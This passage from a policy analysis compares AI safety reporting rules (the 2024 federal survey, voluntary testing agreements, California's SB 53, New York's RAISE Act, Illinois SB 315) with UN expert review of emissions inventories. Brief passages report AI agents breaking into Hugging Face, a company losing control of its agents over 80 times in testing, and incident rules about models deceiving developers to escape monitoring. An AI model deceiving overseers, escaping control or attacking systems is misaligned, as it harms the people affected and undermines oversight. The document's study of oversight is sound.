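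### What became of the 2024 answers

Three days after the survey went out, Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies would start reporting. The bureau's proposal confirms that it collected information through the survey, but does not state how many companies replied, what tests they described or whether anyone found a mistake. It also does not mention any review of the answers. Officials may have reviewed them privately, in which case the act's confidentiality rules would have kept the results from the public.

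The bureau disclosed that the lowest threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Few companies may therefore have had a qualifying model to report in the first year, although planned training runs also counted. The bureau's estimate of "zero to 15" companies is surprisingly vague, given that it had surveyed them eight months earlier. It may have wanted to keep their answers confidential, or not have known which companies would cross the threshold next.

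### How one signature ended the scheme

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 360 days after the survey went out. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces the revocation to a single line in Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders.

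The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could send out a similar survey. But reviewers learn a lot by comparing a report with the previous one, as the climate team did with the EU's land-use figures, and they have little chance to do this under a scheme that may disappear after an election.

A final rule would have lasted somewhat longer, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and consider comments before it can drop a rule. It would still have been vulnerable, since the bureau cited the revoked order as part of its authority. A statute would have been more secure, because only Congress can repeal one. Publishing the findings might also have helped, because researchers, journalists or insurers who used them each year would have had a reason to defend the scheme. Hardly anyone outside the government had seen the reports, so few had such a reason.

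Legislation can take much longer than an executive order. The EU took more than five years to go from first proposing its AI Act to being able to fine developers of general-purpose models, while the US order produced a survey in three months. A government worried about fast progress in AI could reasonably begin with an order, as long as it starts work on a statute at the same time.

### The voluntary arrangements that followed

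Trump signed an order in January 2025 to reduce the regulatory burden on AI and another that December to counter state AI laws, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some states have passed reporting laws anyway. At the federal level, companies now choose whether to take part.

| Arrangement | What a company provides | Who examines it | Who sees the result |
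|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release | NIST's AI testing centre | The government and the company; no duty to publish |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Federal agencies, mainly those responsible for security | The tests for choosing models are classified |
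| White House accord, September 2026 | Access to its safety controls | An outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board |

Under the testing agreements, government scientists can check a company's reported scores by running their own tests. This is different from reviewing the company's report, because an agency can test a model thoroughly without asking why the company reported a lower score. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not include every frontier company.

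The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. At the invented rate of €1,000 a day used earlier, reviewing 30 models a year would cost a quarter to a half of the US centre's budget.

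Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more money.

The centre has continued some technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified the knowledge as potentially harmful. The questions are secret, so developers cannot train their models on them. A reviewer could use the scores to check a developer's claims about chemical risks, but the centre would first need company reports to compare them with.

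Executive Order 14409 comes closer to a review, although it covers only hacking. Officials use a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and companies may then choose to let the government examine those models before release. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline or the access period is too short.

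An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump withdrew it in May after reportedly worrying that it would hold back American companies in competition with China. The ten-week review sketched earlier would fit into 90 days but not 30, so under a 30-day limit officials would probably have to drop the draft report and the company's comments.

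Trump's AI executive order prohibits licensing or advance approval of models (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026), but a frank answer may still harm a company. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. The government was right to keep some way of stopping a dangerous model. But without published rules on how it may use what a company tells it, lawyers will probably advise companies to say as little as possible.

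The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials must write up their findings or whether the company gets a chance to correct them.

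Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

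The accord provides for outside examination and follow-up, which the 2024 rule did not. But the government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing, so two auditors using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about similar safeguards. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can already limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, which gives an auditor reason to be lenient.

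By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. It could begin by asking each company for the auditor's report and having the testing centre send back questions. The centre would need more staff for this, and the companies would have to agree to answer.

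## State transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois

California makes frontier developers publish some of the information that the 2024 federal survey kept secret. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and later changes to the model, a point the proposed federal rule left open.

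### What developers owe under SB 53

A "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models in-house. The company decides what to promise on each subject, but it must then keep the promise. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

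The transparency report covers one new or substantially modified model and is due by the day of release. Every frontier developer must include seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
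- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else they did to follow their framework.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies may put all the required information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. Training compute is not required, so the report need not contain the figures for either compute estimate worked out earlier.

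Developers send two other documents to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

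Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The maximum is small even for a large developer. In the earlier invented example, where concealment earned a company $20 million, a $1 million penalty would raise the expected loss only from $5 million to $5.1 million.

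### Who reads the documents

| Document | Who receives it | Must an official review it? | Must an official reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | No | No |
| Transparency report | The public | No | No |
| Internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |

If an employee who works on safety incidents reports a danger through a large developer's internal channel, the law requires the company to send that person monthly updates on its investigation. The law entitles no one else to a response, including a developer that sends the state a careful risk summary.

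The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters, and SB 53 does not require it to employ AI specialists. The Attorney General may end up with more of the expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". According to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, he told Reuters in February 2026 about a programme to build in-house AI expertise. But he brings lawsuits, and his staff also handle other problems, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with children.

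A clerk could check in a few minutes that a transparency report exists and has all 11 items. Suppose a company writes: "We tested the model's hacking skills and found the risk acceptable. No outside evaluator took part." That arguably covers three of the four summaries, although a court might want more. Someone reviewing the content would ask what score the model got, how many attempts it had and what score the company would have considered unacceptable, but nobody in California has the job of asking these questions.

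Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Two reports from the same day

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies published system cards.

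The most important information these reports must include is the results of the risk assessments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) presents them as ratings on the company's own scale. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for biology and, for the first time, for cybersecurity, but not for AI self-improvement. Anthropic uses a different scale, its AI Safety Levels, so the two companies' ratings are as hard to compare as those in the EU's Model Reports.

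The amount of detail also differed. Anthropic's card had 212 pages, and *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on the forum LessWrong, found far fewer words and test results in OpenAI's release. SB 53 allows both because it sets no minimum length or common format. A longer report is not necessarily better, since readers can easily overlook a required summary in a document that long. A reviewer could start by asking each company for a one-page table showing where each of the 11 items is and what its ratings mean.

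No official figures exist yet for the first year. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised statistics every year from January 2027, but these will cover only incidents, so they will not show how good the transparency reports were.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within five days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had rated the model "High" and released it without those safeguards.

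OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said the system card clarified it. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model lacked this ability.

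The Midas Project doubted that conclusion, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the best scores on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, did not think the framework was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

This is an unusual case of an ambiguous rule, because the company under suspicion wrote it. OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along, but it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it, which makes the explanation harder to trust. OpenAI had a legal duty to publish a modified framework with its reasons within 30 days if the clarification materially changed the framework, but not if it only explained the existing text.

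A facilitative reviewer could have asked when OpenAI adopted this reading, whether the company had applied it to earlier models, and how the model scored on the substitute tests. The reviewer would probably have recommended rewriting the sentence. That would have helped with the next model but would not have settled whether OpenAI broke its promise on this one. A prosecutor can settle that in court but has good reasons to stay silent until then, so the public got neither an explanation nor a decision.

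### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53 and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer makes that judgement first, as in the EU.

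California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, which every major AI company shares, and that it was cooperating with the Attorney General.

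The complaint also contains rare evidence of how a developer answers compulsory questions. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he alleges that it otherwise answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI has not answered his "detailed questions".

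This is one side's account, and some of the redactions may protect security details. If it is accurate, compelling answers produced one important number but little explanation. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to be careful about what it says, so the case does not show that OpenAI would have told a friendlier reviewer more.

### What New York and Illinois add

| | California | New York | Illinois |
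|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Regular outside check | None | None | Annual independent audit |

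New York's frameworks and transparency reports will be identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main addition is a dedicated office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, notes that the office can make its own rules, and Davis Polk explains that it shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General. The office is part of the department that supervises banks and insurers, so the department has plenty of experience in questioning companies about risk, though less in AI. From 2028, the office must also publish annual reports on AI safety, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an online encyclopedia entry.

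Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, according to Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have suitable experience and get access to all necessary material, but must follow the developer's security rules.

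The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a software distributor. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may encourage lenient audits. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send the report to the state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which would raise the expected loss in the earlier example only to $5.3 million.

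California followed with two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Under SB 813, a state agency will approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. In its analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes them as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. The system is voluntary, according to a news report republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so a developer that wants to conceal problems can decline to take part.

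### How an audit differs from a review

An auditor compares evidence with fixed criteria and gives a formal opinion on whether the company met them. A facilitative review does not include such an opinion.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model's hacking skills before release. It gives a model one attempt per task, and the model solves 10% of them. An auditor inspects the logs, confirms that the test took place before release and concludes that the developer kept its promise. A reviewer asks why the model had only one attempt per task and recommends ten.

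If the company had promised ten attempts and secretly made only one, the auditor would probably find this in the logs, but a reviewer who saw only the report might never notice.

The roles of auditor and reviewer are hard to combine, because an auditor who advises a company on its tests will have to judge that advice the following year. Audits also give companies a reason to make vague promises, since a promise to do "appropriate testing" is hard to break. An auditor would have to choose one reading of OpenAI's ambiguous sentence before giving an opinion, while a reviewer could publish both readings and ask the company to decide which one applies from now on.

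The law firm Cooley describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting safety procedures to proving that they work as intended. That is partly true. An audit can show that a company follows its procedures, but it can show that they would prevent a disaster only if the audit criteria cover that too.

### Where an expert review would fit

| Law | What is possible now | What needs a change in the law |
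|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | State staff ask follow-up questions about incident reports; outside experts question the published reports | A duty to answer, a common format, and outside experts' access to confidential summaries |
| RAISE Act | The office sets a common format by rule and publishes frequent faults in its annual report | Possibly a duty to answer questions about content, if the rule-making power does not stretch that far |
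| SB 315 | State staff read the audit reports and send questions | A duty to answer, and advice on improving the tests |
| SB 813 | An approved organisation offers a review to companies that want one | Compulsory participation |

California could have an unofficial review almost immediately. Every transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer, so a university could assemble a team of experts, send questions about each new report and publish the replies. The developer could ignore the questions, but SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even outside required documents. A large developer could therefore be fined for lying to the experts about such risk, but not for an honest and reasonable mistake.

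Confidential documents are harder to include in an expert review. Only "personnel with a specific need to know" may see the internal-use reports, which probably rules out a panel of outside experts. The legislature would have to give the panel access and require developers to answer its questions. OpenAI now wants California to toughen SB 53, so an amendment may be politically possible.

An amendment should also limit how the state can use companies' answers. SB 53 does not stop the Attorney General from using what a company tells the Office of Emergency Services, and most company lawyers will notice this after the November lawsuit. The written referral rule proposed earlier would set this limit.

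## Whether expert review improved national emissions inventories

Expert teams began reviewing individual countries' inventories in 2000, so the climate regime has about 25 years of experience with a method that AI regulators have barely tried. The inventories could have improved in four ways, and each needs a separate test.

| Improvement | How to test for it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
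| Fewer gaps | Count missing tables, gases and years | Whether the new figures are right |
| Better documentation | Have an outsider try to repeat the calculations | Errors in the data that went into them |
| Corrected errors | Follow each review finding into later reports | Errors that no reviewer noticed |
| Figures closer to true emissions | Compare them with data the country did not supply | Which entry is wrong |

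To credit the reviews with any of these improvements, one would also want a comparison group of similar countries that followed the same reporting rules without a review, but nobody set one up.

### Fewer gaps

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined the inventories twice. GAO's *Climate Change* (2003) summarises the latest reviews of four rich countries. The reviewers found the British and American inventories largely complete, but Germany's 2001 submission contained only summary figures and trends, with no detailed tables for each sector. Germany and Japan both left out the document that explains their methods, so the reviewers could not tell whether Germany had fixed earlier problems. By 2003 all four countries were submitting the methods document and most of the required data.

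GAO's *Climate Change* (2010) contains yearly counts for all the industrialised countries required to report, including Russia and much of eastern Europe.

| Year | Countries that had to report | Submitted data tables | Submitted them on time | Submitted the document on methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 39 | 21 | 4 | Not yet required |
| 2001 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 18 |
| 2004 | 40 | 38 | 26 | 37 |
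| 2007 | 41 | 41 | 18 | 40 |
| 2010 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

The dip in punctuality in 2007 may have come from the extra reports the Kyoto Protocol required that year. Reporting otherwise improved greatly, and the secretariat partly credited the reviews. But 32 countries were already submitting tables in 2000, the first year of trial reviews, so more than half of the rise from 21 to 41 came before reviewers could have had much effect. The document on methods is stronger evidence that review helped. The number of countries submitting it doubled between 2001 and 2004, while the reviews expanded from a trial covering 8 to 21 inventories a year to an annual review of every country. From 2003, experts also refused to review submissions that lacked the document.

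The reporting rules changed in the same years. Until 2003, countries could rate their confidence in each estimate as high, medium or low, and nobody had defined these words. GAO points out that a country could rate two estimates "medium" when one had an uncertainty of 35% and the other 60%. From 2004, countries had to give percentages. This made the inventories more informative, but the improvement came from the governments that changed the rules rather than from expert review. An AI regulator that introduces better reporting rules and expert review in the same year will also have difficulty separating their effects.

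In 2010, GAO went further and described the inventories of the seven largest industrialised emitters as generally of high quality. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because GAO took the judgement from the review reports and did not assess the inventories itself. The reviewers judged whether countries had followed the guidelines, and Russia's inventory passed despite an uncertainty of about 40% in either direction. That is 800 million tonnes, slightly more than Canada's total emissions.

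### Countries that had no reviews

Developing countries also reported their emissions, but expert teams did not review their inventories individually. They are the nearest thing to a comparison group, and their inventories were much worse. GAO looked at seven large emitters in 2010:

- The latest inventories of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia stopped at 1994.
- Four of the seven left out synthetic gases, such as those used in refrigerators.
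- None of the seven documented its methods adequately or used a comparable format.

The gap between developed and developing countries' inventories doesn't show how much review helped, because developing countries also had looser rules, less money and no binding targets. GAO asked outside experts what kept developing countries' inventories from improving. Of the 12 who gave a view, 11 mentioned weak incentives, eight mentioned a lack of money or other resources, and six mentioned the looser rules. Only one mentioned the lack of feedback from reviewers.

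Mexico improved its inventories without such a review. It was the only developing country that had submitted two inventories by 2003, although it had compiled them separately and could not easily build the second on the first. By 2010 it had submitted four, and the latest covered all the main gases for every year from 1990 to 2006. It was also the only one of the seven to identify its most important sources. But it dropped the uncertainty analysis it had included in 2006, which a reviewer comparing the two reports would probably have questioned.

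Some of the help these countries needed was cheap. GAO cites a National Research Council committee's estimate that spending about $11 million over five years, or about $220,000 per country per year, could significantly improve the inventories of ten large developing emitters. Three of GAO's experts recommended continuous support, because money for single projects encouraged governments to assemble a team, write a report and then disband the team. Reviewers' questions are then of little use because the people who could answer them are no longer working on the inventory.

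Reviews probably also helped countries that did not undergo them. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2023) records that 78 countries outside the industrialised group supplied reviewers between 2000 and 2023. These reviewers could apply what they learned to their own countries' inventories. If they did, the difference between reviewed and unreviewed countries understates the benefit of review by an unknown amount.

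### How little the totals changed

In *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, Pulles tested whether the figures themselves changed. The UN's website kept only the latest version of each inventory, but the secretariat let him use databases with the older versions. He analysed the inventories that industrialised countries submitted in 2007 and each year from 2010 to 2014. Every submission contains new figures for earlier years, so the 2010 to 2014 submissions gave him five estimates of each country's emissions in 2008.

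He first excluded land use and calculated, for each country, the standard deviation of the five estimates as a percentage of the national total. At most 30% to 40% of the totals varied by more than a few percent, and the larger variations were mainly in countries with low emissions. Countries usually estimate the uncertainty of their totals at 3% to 8%, so most changes were within the range they had already declared.

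The estimates for individual sectors varied two to three times as much as the totals. Random variation would produce roughly this pattern, because errors in different sectors partly cancel out when added. With ten independent sectors of equal size, the total would vary about a third as much as each sector (1 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32). Some countries also moved a source from one sector to another, which changes the estimates for both sectors but not the total.

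Pulles then compared each submission with the next. Most sector figures changed by between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many increases as decreases. The group's total for 1990 and other early years did rise from one submission to the next, but at least partly because Turkey, Kazakhstan, Malta and Cyprus had begun to report.

For land use, by contrast, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported that their land had emitted greenhouse gases in some submissions and absorbed them in others. Successive review teams accepted these changes, so Pulles mostly blamed the IPCC's guidance, which he thought was either underdeveloped or open to different readings. He suggested leaving land use out of the reports if the cause was instead real scientific uncertainty.

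He concluded that the reviews, which took about 4,000 working days a year, had some aspects of "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut". Nobody could show that the new totals were closer to the truth than the old ones. However, he did not think the work was wasted. He argued that reviews improved the documentation, gave governments confidence in one another's data and deterred cheating. His evidence for better documentation is that the documents on methods got longer, which does not necessarily make them clearer. He did not test whether reviews deterred cheating.

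### What stable totals can hide

It is easy to read too much into Pulles's result, because a correction can be a definite improvement even if it is much smaller than the uncertainty of the total. Suppose a country reports 100 million tonnes, give or take 5%, and a reviewer finds that it counted one power station twice. Removing the extra million tonnes makes the inventory more accurate, even though the new total is still well within the original range.

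The corrections had no consistent direction, as one would expect if reviewers were mostly fixing honest errors. Uncovering widespread deliberate understatement would have pushed the totals up, so either there was little of it or reviewers missed it.

Stable figures can also be stably wrong. In this invented example, both countries put their uncertainty at 5%.

| | True emissions | Five successive estimates for one year | Spread (standard deviation) | Error in the last estimate |
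|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 104, 103, 102, 101, 100 | 1.6% | None |
| Country B | 150 | 100, 101, 99, 100, 100 | 0.7% | One third too low |

Country B's figures look steadier than Country A's, even though A has removed its whole error and B has removed none. Comparing each estimate with the next would show A's consistent fall. But across many countries, about as many initial estimates may have been too low as too high, in which case the increases would cancel out the decreases.

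The cause of the changes is uncertain too. Pulles assumed that most recalculations were responses to reviews, including a country's own checks, but he acknowledged that new statistics and emission factors also lead to them. Countries must give reasons for recalculations, so a researcher could sort the changes by cause. Pulles used totals for 12 broad sectors, which do not include those reasons. An AI regulator could make this sorting easier by keeping every version of a report and requiring each changed figure to be labelled "review finding", "new data" or "new method".

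The study starts in 2007 because its author considered earlier submissions unsuitable, as the review process was still developing. By then every country in the group was submitting its tables, and Germany and Japan had begun explaining their methods long before. The study therefore measures what a mature review system added to established inventories, whereas AI reports under a new system would be more like the climate reports of 2000.

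### What reviewers corrected

Hanle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had seen "material improvements" in reported information as a direct result of UN reviews. They attributed these to the reviewers' recommendations and to what experts learned by taking part, but gave no figures to support the claim. Two of the four authors work for an institute that trains people in emissions accounting and counts over 30% of the UN's roster of experts among its alumni, so they have some interest in the success of reviews.

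Pulles is also one of the four. His two papers are compatible, since reports can become more complete and better explained while the totals stay much the same.

Three of GAO's experts gave similar testimony in 2010. Four others believed that the Kyoto Protocol's link between trading rights and inventory quality had driven improvements in many industrialised countries. Those countries received reviewers' advice while also facing the threat of losing trading rights, and interviews cannot separate the two effects.

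Individual corrections are easier to trace to reviewers. A team pointed out to Australia that changes in how farmers manage cropland affect emissions. Australia's new estimate for 1990 was 138% lower than the old one, equivalent to a source of 100 units becoming a sink of 38. In Greece, reviewers rejected several methods and recommended six adjustments, which lowered the official starting figure for energy emissions from 82 million to 78 million tonnes.

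Germany's estimate of its agricultural emissions is a less clear case. In its 2009 inventory, Germany used newer methods that produced a much lower estimate, and the reviewers objected that it had not followed the guidelines. The next year, Germany went back to its old methods and the estimate rose again. The review made the German figures more comparable with those of other countries, but it made them more accurate only if the old methods were better, which the reviewers did not have to decide. An AI review that insists on a standard test could similarly discourage a developer from using a better one.

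Reviewers also notice many small problems. They criticised the US inventory for relying on measurements of coal's carbon content from 1973 to 1989, and for estimating manure emissions with a 1996 handbook, although dairy cows had since become much more productive. GAO calculated that the outdated handbook lowered the US total by about 0.2%. Pulles would tell reviewers to ignore an error of this size, and he would be right as far as the total is concerned. But the same error was equal to nearly 5% of all US nitrous oxide emissions, so it matters to somebody who wants to know about emissions from cows.

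### Following findings from one review to the next

The annual review reports allow a more direct test than the totals. Each report lists the previous review's recommendations and whether the country has resolved them, is still working on them or has not resolved them. A separate table lists problems that have appeared in three successive reviews without being resolved. Anyone can therefore count how many of a country's findings disappear, return or stay open for years.

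The number of recommendations a country resolves is an imperfect measure of how much its inventory has improved. Suppose that a country receives 40 recommendations and has resolved 32 of them, or 80%, by the third review. If those 32 were requests for clearer wording and the other eight all concern missing data on methane, the biggest problems remain. The eight may also be problems that the country cannot solve in three years, such as the lack of a national forest survey.

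A finding can be marked "resolved" while the fault remains. The EU, for example, could follow the badly worded recommendation about waste burning exactly without closing the gap. The count also leaves out problems the reviewers missed, so a careless team would find few problems and appear to have achieved a lot.

Budget cuts have since made reviews less regular. According to the UNFCCC report for 2023, the secretariat's core budget covered only 44 individual reviews across 2022 and 2023. Experts reviewed 38 inventories in 2022 and just ten in 2023. The three successive reviews that put a fault on the list used to take three years, but could now take much longer.

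The cuts also created a rough natural experiment. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden were reviewed in both 2022 and 2023, while 34 others were reviewed in 2022 but had no individual expert review in 2023. A researcher could check whether the four fixed more of their old faults in their 2024 inventories than the 34 did. Four countries are too few for a firm answer, and the secretariat did not choose them at random. Both groups had also been through many earlier reviews, so the comparison could show only the value of one more. An AI regulator with too few reviewers could get better evidence by choosing at random which of the less critical reports get a full review.

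### Errors that a check against the rules misses

Six of the experts GAO interviewed said that reviewers do not independently verify the figures. Reviewers compare a country's fuel data with international statistics, for example, but those statistics also come from the country. The secretariat replied that a shortage of independent statistics did not mean its process lacked independent verification, since review teams used the statistics that were available.

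The most striking review failure in GAO's report supports the experts' view. In 2009 the national audit office of one industrialised country, which GAO does not name (Country B in the example above), found that the country's inventory might understate actual emissions by about a third because the compilers had used questionable statistics. The agencies responsible generally agreed with the auditors' recommendations. The UN review of that inventory had not mentioned the problem. The auditors could find it because they examined where the statistics came from.

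Scientists can check a country's reported emissions against atmospheric measurements, which do not depend on the country's own records. In a method called atmospheric inversion, they measure the concentration of a gas at many places and use a model of the winds to find the pattern of emissions that best explains the measurements. In 2010 GAO cited the National Research Council committee's view that the available methods did not yet allow independent verification of national estimates, but the methods have improved since.

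*Comparing national greenhouse gas budgets reported in UNFCCC inventories against atmospheric inversions* (Deng et al., 2022) makes this comparison for large countries and groups of countries. The inversions tended to give higher methane emissions than the inventories, particularly for oil and gas producers in Central Asia and around the Persian Gulf. The gap shows that a country can submit a formally acceptable report that leaves out a lot of methane, but not that reviewers missed something, because most of these countries had not been through the annual expert reviews.

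The comparison is harder to interpret for carbon dioxide. The inversions produced larger estimates of the land sink than the inventories did in Russia, Canada and the EU, but atmospheric measurements cannot show whether a forest counts as "managed" under the reporting rules. Results also vary widely between inversions.

Synthetic gases are better suited to checks against atmospheric measurements because many of them have no natural source. *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Say et al., 2016) estimated British emissions of a coolant used in car air conditioners and found them well below the official figures. An important reason for the gap was the inventory's assumption about how often the air conditioners needed refilling. Overstating emissions was against Britain's interest, so this was almost certainly an honest mistake. Expert teams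 had reviewed the inventory repeatedly. They could see that the calculation followed an accepted method, but not that cars leaked less than the compilers assumed.

Countries that face lighter checks can make errors in their forest data that understate their net emissions. Climate Policy Lab (2023), a research group's submission to the UN's global stocktake, cites a finding by Mooney and colleagues that Malaysia overestimated the net effect of its forest sink by as much as four times.

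Comparing an inventory with an atmospheric inversion can show that a reported total is doubtful, but somebody still has to find the faulty assumption. Inversions and reviews therefore work best together. Reviewers can focus their questions where the gap is large, and the documentation they have spent years demanding helps them find the cause.

### The first Paris reviews

The reviews of the first biennial transparency reports have so far described problems but not measured progress. The best guide to the common problems is the list of issues for which the lead reviewers had to agree on a shared approach. It includes missing tables, simple methods used without explanation, and targets with unstated conditions. Most of these are gaps in the reports, and the older reviews also seem to have helped most with gaps of this kind.

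Many developing countries have limited capacity to report. According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, 47 of the 66 developing countries that had reported by the time of the UN's 2025 synthesis used at least one of the exemptions for countries with limited capacity, particularly for the coverage of their inventories and for emissions projections. If fewer of the 47 use the exemptions in their next reports, that would be a useful sign of progress, although better funding could explain it just as easily as review.

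A before-and-after comparison is not possible yet, because countries have until 31 December 2026 to submit their second reports. Each review may take up to 12 months, so many results will not be available before the end of 2027, and the backlog from the first round could push some into 2028. Some countries will also submit their second reports too early to reflect their first review, because that review finished late or had not begun by mid-2026.

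Even then, the first reports will be an imperfect baseline, because industrialised countries had been through inventory reviews since 2000 and UN experts had carried out a lighter "technical analysis" of developing countries' reports since 2015, as Hanle and colleagues note. The way reviewers work is also changing. The lead reviewers welcomed the first version of their common guidance only in September 2025, according to the UNFCCC (2025) record of their meeting, after many teams had already made their visits. If the number of findings falls in the second round, the reports may have improved, or the teams may have learned to leave out trivial points.

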